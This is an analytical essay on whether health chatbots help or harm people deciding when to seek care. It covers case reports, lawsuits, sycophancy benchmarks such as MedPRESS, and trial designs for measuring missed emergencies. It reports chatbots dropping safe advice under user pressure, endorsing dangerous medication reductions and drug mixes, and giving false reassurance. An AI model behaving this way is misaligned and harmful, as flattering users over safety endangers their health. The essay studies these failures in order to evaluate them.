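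An earlier diary study, *Unveiling Usage Patterns and Explaining Usage of Symptom Checker Apps* by Wetzel, Preiser and colleagues, found similar behaviour among 48 Ada users in Germany who kept a daily record for six weeks in 2021. They opened the app on 13% of days, mostly when a symptom was new to them. Afterwards, some searched the internet for more detail, some waited, and some treated themselves. The app gave one participant with a sore throat three possible causes and advised going to an emergency room for each. The participant thought this was exaggerated because there was no fever. People weigh the advice against what they already know, so they may discount later warnings if earlier ones were overcautious.

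### How far self-reports can be trusted

Stated intentions are the weakest kind of self-report. People departed from their stated plans in about a quarter of cases in the EGPRN study and in more than half in ESSENCE. The studies' settings help explain the difference. The EGPRN tool was on the website of a service that most users already wanted to visit, while ESSENCE's Portuguese participants chose between GPs and specialists, had two weeks to change their minds, and saw booking links after stating their plan. How often people depart from their plans seems to depend on what happens between the question and the visit, so no standard correction can predict behaviour from stated intentions.

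Reports of past behaviour are better evidence, but they still overstate adherence. In the survey by Turner and colleagues, 88% of telephone callers to NHS 111 said they had followed the advice fully. The London records show 49% adherence, or 67% excluding primary care advice, which those records track badly. Some of this gap comes from who answers, because people who took the advice and were pleased with the result are probably more likely to return a questionnaire.

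People also misremember the advice. Nakubulwa and colleagues describe an Australian survey in which 94.0% of callers to a GP helpline said they had followed the advice, but only 86.8% reported doing what the helpline had written down. Callers whose actions didn't match the written advice may have believed they had complied. This problem could be worse with chatbots, whose long replies often contain several conditional recommendations. A user told to check a reading and go to hospital if it is high may later remember only part of the instruction.

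Survey answers are therefore more trustworthy for some questions than for others. Most people can say whether they used a chatbot last month, and probably whether they saw a doctor afterwards. It is much harder for them to say whether they skipped a visit because of what the chatbot told them, because they would have to know what they would have done without it. Someone who was never going to pay for an appointment may give the chatbot as the reason, and someone who was reassured by the chatbot may believe they made up their own mind. Gallup's 14% is good evidence that some people stay away from doctors after using AI, but the true share could be well above or below that figure.

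## Harms the record predicts from conversational AI advice

Surveys can show that some people skip a doctor's visit after using AI, but not what happened to them afterwards. Case reports describe those outcomes for individual patients.

### Documented cases

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who accidentally poisoned himself over three months by replacing table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide. He had read that table salt was unhealthy and decided to cut chloride out of his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought the sodium bromide online. He later went to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. His bromide level was more than 200 times the upper limit of normal. He hallucinated, tried to escape from the hospital, and recovered over three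 weeks.

His doctors never saw the conversation, so nobody knows what answer he got from ChatGPT. He remembered reading that bromide can replace chloride, but the answer may have been about other uses, such as cleaning. When Eichenberger and colleagues asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer also included bromide. It came with a note that context matters, but with no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know.

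A Swiss case of delayed care is better documented, because the doctors had the patient's chat log. *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) describes a 63-year-old man who began to see double shortly after a heart procedure. The doctor who had performed it called this a harmless after-effect, but told him to see a GP or go to an emergency department if it happened again. When it did, the man suspected a stroke but hoped for a milder explanation that would save him the trip, so he asked ChatGPT whether visual disturbances were possible after such a procedure. ChatGPT replied that they were and told him to inform his doctor, but added that they usually pass quickly. He stayed at home for about 24 hours, until he had a third episode and called an ambulance. The diagnosis was a transient ischaemic attack, a temporary loss of blood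 supply to part of the brain that can precede a stroke. He went home two days later with no lasting damage.

Saenger and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether the same symptom could be a stroke and got advice not to delay seeking care. The patient had received a correct answer to his own question, but that question did not mention what he feared.

Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit against OpenAI, alleges much greater harm. Scott Winters, a former pastor, had used GPT-4o for months to manage his health problems. He says it advised him to stay in a recliner and limit his movement, and later told him that a tender groin was "not something dangerous". Hours after that exchange, blood clots in both lungs nearly killed him. According to the complaint, his doctors thought the immobility had probably caused the clots, and relatives had urged him to seek care. These are one side's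 claims. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports OpenAI's position that the chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals.

Chatbots have also sent people to hospital in time. TechRadar's *We almost let my dad sleep through a stroke* retells a Reddit post about a man who kept dropping his chopsticks at dinner. His hand was numb, his mouth looked uneven and his speech sounded strange. He then seemed to improve, and his family nearly let him sleep it off. ChatGPT told them it sounded like a stroke or something related and they should get emergency help despite the improvement. The advice described in the post was right, though the post is the only evidence for the story.

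### Why the cases give no rate

These cases show that a chatbot's advice can plausibly contribute to a poisoning, a delay or a rescue. They can't show how often, because almost none of what happens after health conversations is published. For a harm to become a case report, the patient has to mention the chatbot and a doctor has to think the case worth writing up. Someone who dies at home after false reassurance may never appear in any record, and neither will someone whom a chatbot correctly told to rest.

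People who publish cases also choose them for a purpose. OpenAI's *When answers ran out, she asked ChatGPT* (2026) describes a woman whose doctors found thyroid cancer after ChatGPT had suggested a blood test. Lawyers suing OpenAI look for cases in which its advice did harm. Even a complete collection of both kinds of case would not show how common either is, because it would not include the number of people who asked for advice.

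The number of published cases is a poor guide to how often ChatGPT's health advice causes serious harm. If the advice seriously harmed one in 100,000 of the 40 million people who ask for it each day, there would be about 400 cases a day. At one in 10 million, there would be about four a day, or 1,460 a year. Both rates would produce far more cases than anyone has published, so the published cases are consistent with either, even though one rate is a hundred times the other.

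A single case also rarely shows what would have happened without the chatbot. The Swiss patient's doctor had already reassured him once, and he was looking for a reason to stay at home, which he might have found in a web search.

### A model of missed emergencies

To predict whether a tool does more harm than good, we need to count the people it keeps away from urgent care and the people it sends there. A simple model does this with five quantities:

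- N is the number of users.
- e is the share of users who have an emergency.
- u is the share of those emergencies that the tool under-triages.
- c is the share of people with an emergency who would have sought urgent care without the tool.
- f is the share of people who follow the advice when it differs from what they would have done.

If the tool's errors are independent of the users' own errors, the two counts are:

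People newly kept away = N × e × u × c × f

People newly sent = N × e × (1 − u) × (1 − c) × f

Suppose 100,000 people use a tool and 2% of them, or 2,000, have an emergency. The tool under-triages 20% of these, or 400 people. If 80% of people with an emergency would have sought urgent care unaided, 320 of the 400 would have gone. If 70% of people follow the tool's advice, 224 of those 320 now stay away. The tool recognises the other 1,600 emergencies. Of these people, 320 would have stayed at home unaided, and 224 of them now seek care, so the two effects cancel out. The table shows what happens at other rates of under-triage.

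| Emergencies under-triaged | Newly kept away | Newly sent | Net change in people who get urgent care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 448 | 168 | −280 |
| 20% | 224 | 224 | 0 |
| 10% | 112 | 252 | +140 |
| 5% | 56 | 266 | +210 |

Subtracting the first count from the second gives the net effect:

N × e × f × [(1 − u)(1 − c) − u × c] = N × e × f × [(1 − c) − u]

The two u × c terms have opposite signs and cancel, leaving the share of emergencies that people miss on their own (1 − c) minus the share that the tool misses (u). The tool therefore helps on balance when it misses fewer emergencies than its users would have missed without it. The number of users, the share of emergencies and the rate of adherence change the size of the net effect but not its direction.

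A tool that helps on balance can still do serious harm. At 10% under-triage, 252 people get urgent care they would otherwise have missed, but 112 others who would have gone now stay at home, for a net gain of 140. Reports of both rescues and disasters would appear at every rate in the table, which is another reason why they can't be used to tell whether the tool does more good than harm.

The existing evidence doesn't settle it either. In the 2025 review by Kopka and colleagues, laypeople missed about 32% of emergencies in written cases. ChatGPT Health missed more than that in the Mount Sinai test, and ChatGPT-5.5 missed far fewer in the later study of breathing problems. But the studies used different cases, and laypeople might also have missed more of the harder ones. A fair test would measure u and c for the same emergencies, among people who would ask a chatbot. Those people are probably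 less sure than average that they need care, so they may miss more emergencies on their own, leaving more room for a tool to help.

The 70% adherence figure is probably too high, because published adherence rates include people who would have done the same thing without any advice, while f counts only people who change what they do because of it. In the German experiment, most participants kept their first choice whatever the tool advised. If f were 30%, a tool with 10% under-triage would keep 48 people away from care and send 108 to it, so both the harm and the benefit would be much smaller.

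The model also leaves out false alarms. If the tool wrongly told 10% of the other 98,000 users to go to hospital, 70% of them followed the advice, and none would have gone otherwise, hospitals would get 6,860 unnecessary visits. That is 49 for each of the 140 extra people who get urgent care. Whether this is acceptable depends on how bad a missed emergency is compared with an unnecessary visit.

### Shared errors and unequal adherence

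People and tools probably don't make their errors independently. An emergency with vague symptoms is hard for both to recognize, and a tool that knows only what the user typed may repeat the user's mistake, as with Marta's unreported breathlessness.

Suppose that b is the share of emergencies that both the tool and the person would miss. The tool can't newly keep these people away, because they weren't going, and it can't newly send them, because it misses their emergency as well. The two counts become:

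People newly kept away = N × e × f × (u − b)

People newly sent = N × e × f × [(1 − c) − b]

Subtracting one from the other cancels b. The table applies the earlier figures to a tool that misses 10% of emergencies and people who would miss 20% of them unaided.

| Emergencies missed by both | Newly kept away | Newly sent | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 140 | 280 | +140 |
| 2% (independent errors) | 112 | 252 | +140 |
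| 8% | 28 | 168 | +140 |
| 10% (people also miss everything the tool misses) | 0 | 140 | +140 |

The number of people a tool harms therefore depends heavily on overlap, even though the net effect stays the same. In the last row, the tool doesn't harm anyone by keeping them away from care. An audit that reports only the under-triage rate can't distinguish between these rows.

Unequal adherence changes the net effect. People may find it easier to accept advice to stay at home than advice to go to hospital, which can cost them money and mean a night in a waiting room. Suppose 80% follow advice to stay at home and 40% follow advice to go to hospital, roughly the rates for self-care and emergency department advice among London callers to NHS 111. With independent errors, a tool that misses 10% of emergencies then keeps 128 people away from hospital and sends 144 there, so the net gain falls from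 140 to 16. A tool that misses 20% keeps 256 away and sends 128. To do more good than harm, the tool must miss fewer than 11% of emergencies, compared with 20% under equal adherence.

People may instead follow alarms more often than reassurance. If 80% follow an alarm and only 40% follow reassurance, a tool can miss up to a third of emergencies and still help on balance. The German interviews offer some support for this pattern, since confused users often chose more urgent care. The London rates may also overstate how persuasive reassurance is, because many callers given self-care advice were probably happy to stay at home anyway. Nobody seems to have measured the two rates separately among people who turned out to have an emergency. Overlap also affects the net result when adherence is unequal, because each shared error removes one person from both groups and the two groups no longer count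 equally.

### Findings that should carry over to chatbots

Some findings about symptom checkers depend more on the user than on the technology, so they should hold for chatbots too. People leave out facts they consider unimportant, as users did in the Oxford trial, or ask a narrow question, as the Swiss patient did. A chatbot can miss more information than a symptom checker because nothing forces the user to answer a question about sudden onset or shortness of breath.

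Many people will probably ignore advice from conversational AI too, because many users of NHS 111 online ignored its advice for reasons unrelated to the software. This limits both the harm from bad advice and the benefit from good advice.

Chatbots vary widely in accuracy, as symptom checkers do, so no single figure describes them all. A chatbot's accuracy can also change over time, because a company can replace the model behind the same product name without the user noticing.

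### Findings that may not carry over

The caution of the 2015 symptom checkers is a much less reliable guide to how chatbots will behave. It came partly from fixed rules, while a chatbot's caution comes from training and can change with the conversation. In the 2026 audits, chatbots often raised false alarms about mild complaints, but this did not reliably protect people with emergencies.

A symptom checker can usually do no worse than leave an existing illness untreated, and the number of emergencies in the model above (N × e) caps that harm. A chatbot will also discuss doses, supplements, diets and whether to stop a medicine. The man with bromide poisoning had no medical history and no emergency when he asked his question. His emergency began with what he did after the answer, so an under-triage rate would not include it.

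### Persuasive text and follow-up questions

A chatbot's replies are often clearer and kinder than a doctor's. In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, physicians rated ChatGPT's answers to health questions as more empathetic, more useful and more often correct than those experienced doctors had given on a web forum. They also found less potentially harmful advice in ChatGPT's answers. But clarity also makes wrong advice more convincing. The Swiss patient called his doctors' explanation "partly incomprehensible" and described ChatGPT's answer as a "valuable, precise and understandable risk assessment".

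A chatbot's persuasive reply can even outweigh the opinions of doctors who disagree with it. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) describes an elderly man with leukaemia whose chatbot had wrongly convinced him that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make it worse. His son consulted two doctors who had written a study the chatbot cited, and both contradicted the chatbot. The man still refused treatment, and by the time he relented it was too late. A symptom checker's one-page result is unlikely to inspire this much trust.

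Follow-up questions could prevent much of the harm that results when patients describe their symptoms poorly. In *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, a physician's summary of the evidence, Lin argues that chatbots need to get much better at asking for facts that patients don't know are relevant. Chatbots could do this better than symptom checkers because they can follow up on remarks that no menu covers, but so far they seldom ask when they should.

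What chatbots ask also matters. According to the Winters complaint, when he asked about a prostate test in February 2025, GPT-4o asked whether he would like help developing a treatment plan. Later it asked, "Would you like specific strategies to target your situation?" and he accepted. Such questions keep the conversation going and move it from information towards treatment, but they don't help rule out a serious illness. Counting a chatbot's questions would miss this difference.

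### Pressure from users

A user who dislikes a symptom checker's result can start again and change their answers, but can't argue with it. If a user argues with a chatbot, it may agree with them even when they are wrong, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

Joy and Farhan (2026), in *MedPRESS*, measured how often models agree with unsafe health beliefs as users press them. They used 600 scripted conversations, each about one unsafe belief, such as the belief that a worrying symptom needs no care. The user first asks about the belief, then cites personal experience, the opinions of friends, and something found online, and finally demands agreement. Across 20 models, the share of answers that agreed with the unsafe belief rose from 5.9% after the first message to 58.5% after the second and 75.7% after the fifth. The models did worst on conversations about symptoms and whether to seek care.

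Most of these models had therefore given safe advice at first and abandoned it without receiving any new medical facts. A test that stopped after the first reply would have rated them as quite safe. But 75.7% is not an estimate of what happens to ordinary users, because the script keeps pushing regardless of the model's reply, few people would argue through all five stages, and an answer that mixed warnings with agreement counted as unsafe. Most of the models were also open-weight ones that fewer people use for health advice. GPT-5.4-Mini did best, agreeing in 22% of its answers, but it still agreed at least once in half of the conversations.

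Manoranjan and colleagues tested whether a patient's insistence could change a model's diagnosis. Nine models, including the ones behind the free versions of ChatGPT and Claude, read 1,391 cases and listed the five most likely conditions for each. A simulated patient then insisted three times on a particular wrong diagnosis without adding any symptoms. On average, the models moved that diagnosis to the top of their list in 23.2% of conversations. When it was close to the correct one, Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. When the patient claimed to have an invented disease, the rate was 0% for Claude Sonnet 5, 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Luna, and 50.0% for Gemma-3-27B, an older open-weight model.

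A model can resist the patient's own theory and still change its first answer. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of the conversations about a close alternative, mostly to a third condition the patient had never mentioned. Some of these changes may have corrected a wrong first answer, since many of the cases were hard. But a user who argues for long enough can end up with a different diagnosis for no medical reason.

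*Why LLMs Give In* (2026) reports that models gave in nearly three times as often when the user challenged an earlier answer as when the false claim was in the first message. It also found that sycophancy varied more between medical questions than between models. If Marta starts by saying she thinks she has a strain, the chatbot may well disagree. If it advises a scan and she replies that she had the same pain last year, it is more likely to back down. People who want to stay at home have the most reason to push back, so pressure will tend to turn correct alarms into reassurance. This raises u in the missed-emergency model for the users who were likely to follow reassurance.

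### Treatment advice

The most serious allegations concern medicines and drugs. *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a 31-year-old woman in Seattle with severe epilepsy. ChatGPT helped her reduce her epilepsy medicine from 400 mg towards zero and reassured her about warning signs. She died of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, and her parents are suing OpenAI. *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she had been sending ChatGPT more than 1,500 messages a week. When she asked about cutting pills, apparently an antidepressant, without telling her doctor, ChatGPT agreed and called this a common form of "self-initiated dosage adjustment". Several medical professionals said they had never heard the term.

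Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) describes another family's claim that ChatGPT recommended a mixture of Xanax and kratom to a student on the day he overdosed and suggested he could add Benadryl.

Symptom checker research provides almost no evidence on how often this happens, because symptom checkers don't give such advice. The missed-emergency model needs an extra term for emergencies that the advice creates. Suppose that 5% of the 98,000 users without an emergency ask about changing a treatment or taking a substance, that the chatbot endorses something dangerous in 1% of these cases, and that 20% of those users do it when they otherwise wouldn't have. The chatbot then creates about 10 emergencies. If pressure from users raised the rate of dangerous endorsements to 10%, it would create about 98, offsetting most of the net gain of 140 from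 a tool with 10% under-triage. These inputs are guesses, but they show that a chatbot could be better than its users at triage and still do little good overall.

### The case that better models will remove most of the harm

The documented cases of serious harm involve old models. The Swiss patient used GPT-3.5, the man with bromide poisoning used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and Winters used GPT-4o, a model notorious for its sycophancy. Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* reports that OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, and that the company says the student's conversations took place on a version that is no longer available. In *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, Illingworth (2026) put the same question to four current chatbots in October. None repeated the bromide error, but their answers left things out.

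The model of missed emergencies gives a more general reason for optimism. A tool can help if it misses fewer emergencies than its users do, and users miss many. If under-triage fell to 2% with the other values unchanged, the tool would keep 22 people away from emergency care and send 274 to it. The reanalysis by Yamin and colleagues suggests that part of the remaining under-triage comes from a threshold that developers could change without new medical knowledge.

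The failures in conversation also look fixable. A developer can train a model to ask when a headache began, to put the main recommendation first, and to stand by it. In the *MedPRESS* test, a simple instruction not to be sycophantic reduced unsafe agreement from 58% to 44%, and reasoning before answering helped three of the four models that Joy and Farhan tested with it. The widely used models resisted invented diseases far better than most of the older open models.

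### The case that they will not

Better medical knowledge removes only the errors caused by a lack of knowledge. Suppose a chatbot misses 5% of emergencies when it has all the facts, but 15% of users with an emergency leave out the decisive symptom and the chatbot never asks about it. If it misses all of those emergencies, its real rate of under-triage is 19%. Halving the errors it makes with full information would halve the error rate in an audit that uses complete cases, but would lower the real rate only to 17%.

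The models in *MedPRESS* usually gave the safe answer before they abandoned it, so sycophancy isn't a lack of knowledge. Commercial incentives may sustain the problem, because users tend to prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. In tests by Manoranjan and colleagues, larger models and medical training reduced sycophancy but didn't eliminate it.

As chatbots become more reliable, people will probably also follow their reassurance more often, check it less, and ask about more serious decisions. The number of people harmed can therefore grow while the product improves. If under-triage halved from 10% to 5% but three times as many people used the tool, the number newly kept away from care would rise from 112 to 168. The net gain would rise much more, from 140 to 630, so this is not an argument against better chatbots. Harm from treatment advice could grow in the same way, but without the same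 guarantee of a larger benefit.

The gravest cases also developed over months of conversation, in which Winters and the woman in Seattle came to trust a chatbot. According to the Winters complaint, the chatbot's disclaimers became rarer as the conversations grew longer. Current models may handle such relationships much better than GPT-4o did, but the evidence of progress comes mostly from tests that use single questions and short scripts.

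The optimistic case is convincing when someone describes a recognisable emergency and asks what to do. Current models are already good at this, and the remaining errors should become rarer. The case is much weaker for people who leave out the decisive symptom, argue until the advice changes, or adjust their own medicines over many weeks. For them, the harm depends on whether developers train chatbots to ask for missing information and to keep to their advice when users push back. Higher scores on complete written cases don't guarantee that chatbots will do either.

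## Evaluation designs that capture real behaviour

Nobody seems to have compared how often a chatbot misses emergencies with how often its users would have missed the same emergencies unaided. That comparison would show whether the tool does more good than harm, but most study designs don't allow it.

| Design | Steps it observes | Main bias | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit with written cases | Advice | Tidy cases and fixed answer formats change the score | Low: a few people for a few days |
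| Simulated patient | Imitated description, advice, imitated decision | Simulated patients are too alike and describe symptoms too well | Low: mostly computing time |
| Randomised experiment with written cases | Advice, understanding, stated decision; sometimes description | The illness is invented and the decision has no consequences | Moderate: hundreds of paid participants or more |
| Supervised clinical use | Description, advice, later diagnosis | Patients have already sought care, and supervisors correct errors | High per person: a clinician watches every conversation |
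| Linked-record cohort | Description, advice, plan, action, part of the illness | No control group, and people who stay at home leave no record | Moderate to high: agreements with every record holder |
| Randomised trial in a live product | Potentially every step | People drop out after randomisation | High in total, low per person |

Only the last two designs record what people do, and only the last shows what they would have done without the tool. The cheaper designs are useful for ruling tools out. If a chatbot misses an obvious stroke in an audit, we don't need a large trial to know it is unsafe. But a good result from these designs is weak evidence of safety. In the Oxford trial, simulated patients poorly predicted how real participants would do. In the Australian study, changing the wording and answer format raised the same six models' under-triage of emergencies from 17% to 50%.

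### A supervised test with 98 patients

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is Google's system for interviewing patients about their symptoms. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested it at a primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. Patients who had booked an urgent appointment chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. It suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor and wrote a summary the doctor could read before the visit. Of the 114 patients who started, 100 finished the chat, and 98 of those also saw the doctor.

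A physician watched every chat through screen sharing and had to stop it if anyone seemed at risk of harming themselves or others, if it badly upset the patient, if the advice could cause harm, or if the patient asked to stop. No physician stopped a chat.

A small study with no events can't rule out a fairly high event rate. If the true rate is p, the probability of no events in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 98 patients, the upper limit on the rate is therefore about 3%. If one conversation in 100 needed stopping, a study of this size would still have a 37% chance of recording no stops. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 conversations without a stop.

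A stop is also a narrow measure of safety. Brodeur and colleagues report that supervisors added or corrected something three times, once to ask about symptoms that would rule out an emergency, once to explain when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct a date. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which covers the published version, puts the number of such chats at up to six. Supervisors also talked to every patient afterwards and corrected any errors they had noticed. The study therefore tested AMIE together with a physician, and two of the three remarks concerned emergencies, where advice matters most when no physician is there.

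The study couldn't test whether AMIE recognises emergencies, because clinic staff had already screened them out. It also excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge these limits and add that patients who knew a doctor was watching probably argued less with the chatbot. AMIE therefore faced much less of the pressure that made other models abandon safe advice in scripted tests. The paper's claim that conversational AI can be safe for most urgent care complaints is too strong if no doctor is supervising.

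The results on diagnosis are more informative. Three doctors reviewed the patients' records eight weeks later to establish the final diagnosis, a follow-up that many audits lack. AMIE had listed that diagnosis, or something very close, first in 56% of cases and somewhere on its list in 90%. Reviewers who didn't know the source rated AMIE's lists of diagnoses about as highly as those of the patients' own doctors, although the doctors could examine the patient and read AMIE's summary. The doctors' plans for tests and treatment were more practical and cost-effective than AMIE's.

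*Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026), Google's notice of the paper's publication, highlights a different benefit. Doctors who had read the transcript found it helpful in 33 of 44 visits, but without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether the visits went better than usual. In the Berlin trial by Schmieding and colleagues, many patients believed Ada had improved their conversation with the doctor, but the control group was just as satisfied. Google Research more modestly describes the AMIE study as a first step beyond synthetic scenarios.

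### A trial inside a consumer app

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) included a control group. The team, all from Google, ran the trial in the Google Health app in the United States from November 2025 to May 2026. They enrolled 5,960 adults who wanted to prepare for a doctor's visit and randomly assigned each to one of three chatbots.

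All three chatbots ran on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and differed only in their hidden instructions. The control chatbot was told to stay on health topics, avoid diagnosis and treatment advice, and keep a summary for the visit. The other two also followed a set structure in which they asked about the patient's situation, explained what to expect, gave general health information, and suggested questions for the doctor. One of these two gave shorter answers, but their results were similar, so Tan and colleagues combined them.

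| Outcome | Control chatbot | Structured chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Felt prepared for the visit | 57.0% | 73.8% |
| Felt confident about what to ask | 67.1% | 81.4% |
| Satisfied with the tool | 62.0% | 74.0% |
| Clinicians rated every step as comprehensive | 50.6% | 67.2% |
| Clinicians rated every step as safe | 96.4% | 93.7% |
| Raised the prepared topics at the visit | 9 of 13 | 33 of 46 |

The structured chatbots made people feel better prepared, and clinicians who knew nothing about the study's design rated their conversations as more complete. The difference in safety ratings could be due to chance, but the 95% confidence interval, which runs from about 8 points worse to 3 points better for the structured chatbots, is too wide to establish that they were equally safe. Clinicians rated only a sample of completed conversations, which excludes the 42% that ended early, some perhaps because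 the chatbot was unhelpful.

Only the last row is about behaviour. Two weeks after the chat, the app asked participants whether they had seen a doctor and used the topics they had prepared. Of the 95 who replied, 59 had seen a doctor, and the row covers only them. The trial therefore provides good evidence about how people felt straight after the chat, but almost none about what happened at the doctor's.

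Tan and colleagues' trial also lost much of the protection that randomisation offers. Only 1,656 of the 5,960 participants started a chat, and the researchers analysed 802 of them. They left out empty conversations, conversations that weren't about health, and those that began outside the intended part of the app. These exclusions left 46% of the structured chatbots' conversations but only 37% of the control chatbot's, a gap that chance is unlikely to explain. A structured chatbot probably steers more people towards a health topic, so its instructions may have affected who was included in the analysis. The remaining groups also differed in the visits they were preparing for, with specialist appointments making up 35% of conversations with the structured chatbots and 23% of those with the control chatbot. Most of the benefits held after the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they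 couldn't adjust for differences that weren't recorded.

Everyone in the trial got a chatbot, so the results can't show whether preparing with one is better than preparing without one. But the trial shows that a consumer app can randomly assign thousands of people, obtain their consent and survey them afterwards.

The *SymptomAI* study did this on a larger scale. It randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users to five versions of a chatbot that assessed their symptoms. One let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do, and the other four were designed to draw out more information before the final assessment. These four were on average 28% more accurate, judged by whether their assessments included the diagnosis that the participant later reported from a healthcare provider. This supports the view that follow-up questions could prevent some errors. But only 1,228 participants (9%) reported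 such a diagnosis, and the accuracy results exclude people who never saw a doctor.

### A study that could measure harm

A trial of harm would have to enrol people when they look for advice about a new symptom, before they decide where to go. An app, a health insurer or a service such as NHS 111 online could do this. Marta, for example, would first fill in a short form about her calf pain and say what care she planned to seek. Software would then assign her at random to be offered the chatbot or not. If she wasn't offered it, she would use whatever she normally would.

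Everyone has to fill in the form because the control group has no chatbot transcripts. If researchers looked for emergencies in the transcripts, they would find more in the chatbot group simply because the chatbot asks about symptoms. The form gives clinicians the same information about both groups, recorded before the advice could influence anyone.

Marta would state her plan again after the chat, or after the same interval if she were in the control group. In the chatbot group, the researchers would also keep the full transcript to see whether the chatbot asked about her breathing, whether she argued with its advice, and whether the recommendation changed.

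The researchers would need records from every provider a participant might use, including ambulance services, emergency departments, GPs and private clinics, as well as death registers. The ESSENCE study in Portugal had records from only one private network and never learned what half of its participants did. The researchers would call people with no recorded visit after two days and again after two weeks. Many won't answer, so the researchers should pick a random sample of them and try much harder to reach it. They can use the results to estimate what the other non-responders did, which is better than assuming that everyone who didn't answer was fine.

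Clinicians would judge what care each person had needed without knowing that person's group or the advice they received. They should make two judgements, one from the symptoms known at the time and one from how the illness turned out. The waiting-room study in *Performance of a new symptom checker in patient triage* judged need only in hindsight, which made frightening symptoms with a harmless cause look like needless worry.

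These ratings would take a lot of clinicians' time. In the *SymptomAI* study, clinicians spent more than 250 hours on 517 cases. At that pace, 90,000 cases would take more than 43,000 hours. The researchers could instead have clinicians rate everyone with a warning sign on the form or an urgent event in the records, and a random sample of the others.

The main outcome would be the share of people with an emergency who didn't reach urgent care within a set time, such as 24 hours. The analysis should keep everyone in their randomly assigned group, even those who never opened the chatbot. The researchers should also count unnecessary emergency visits and serious illness that began after the advice, because the main outcome would miss cases like the bromide poisoning.

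Comparing the two groups gives only the net effect. Recording people's plans before and after the advice helps to distinguish those the chatbot sent to care from those it kept away. If Marta plans to go to hospital but decides to stay at home after using the chatbot, it may have kept her away. The control group shows how often people drop such plans anyway.

### How many people it would need

Emergencies are rare, so a trial needs many users to include enough of them. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of emergencies that people miss without and with the tool, the usual formula for the number of emergencies in each group is:

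n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Detecting a fall in missed emergencies from 20% to 15% requires about 900 emergencies per group. If 2% of users have an emergency, each group needs about 45,000 users, for a total of about 90,000.

| Fall in missed emergencies | Emergencies per group | Users per group if 2% have an emergency | Users per group if 5% do |
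|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 10% | 200 | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| 20% to 15% | 900 | 45,000 | 18,000 |
| 20% to 17% | 2,600 | 131,000 | 52,000 |

The last row may be the most realistic. If a chatbot misses 10% of emergencies and only 30% of people change their plans because of it, missed emergencies fall from 20% to 17% in the simple model. The share of users with an emergency is just as uncertain, so the table gives results for two values of that share.

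Low uptake sharply increases the number of people a trial needs. If only half of the people offered the chatbot use it, a five-point fall among users becomes a 2.5-point fall across the whole group, and the trial needs about 191,000 people per group. Randomising only people who have already opened the product and started to describe a symptom requires far fewer participants.

A trial that finds no difference would also leave some doubt. With 900 emergencies per group and 20% missed in both, the 95% confidence interval would run from nearly 4 percentage points worse to nearly 4 points better. Ruling out a smaller harm would require a larger trial.

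A study of 90,000 people would be large for medical research. The Berlin trial planned for only 440, because patients' satisfaction can be measured in every participant, while an emergency can be missed only in the few who have one. NHS 111 online, however, had 661,987 sessions in April 2024, or about 90,000 every four days. Finding users would therefore be easy, but getting their consent, linking their records and reaching those who stayed at home would be harder.

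### Cheaper substitutes

The simplest way to reduce the sample size is to enrol only people with symptoms that are more often serious, such as chest pain or a sudden headache. If 10% of them had an emergency, 9,000 people per group would be enough to detect the fall from 20% to 15%. The result would apply only to those symptoms, and the trial could miss people who don't mention the alarming symptom. But wrong answers about these symptoms do the most damage, so I expect such a trial to come first.

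Researchers could also recruit patients after an emergency. Hospitals could ask everyone admitted with a stroke, a heart attack or a blood clot in the lung when the symptoms began, whether they consulted a chatbot, and whether they would share the conversation. Because every participant had an emergency, a few thousand patients might be enough to compare how long chatbot users and other patients waited to seek care. But chatbot use wouldn't be randomly assigned, so users may differ from other patients in age, income or how worried they were. People who died at home would also be missing.

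A company can compare two versions of its chatbot more cheaply than it can compare the chatbot with nothing, because everyone in a two-version trial is already a user. Such a trial could test whether asking about warning signs first leads more people with an emergency to seek care. But it can't show whether either version is better than no chatbot.

People's care intentions are easier to collect than records of the care they received. Winn and colleagues, for example, had 158,083 sessions from one year of a symptom checker's use. If a new version makes many more people with warning signs plan to stay at home, its developer has good reason to withdraw it without waiting for hospital data. A favourable change in plans is much weaker evidence, because more than half of the ESSENCE participants did not do what they had planned.

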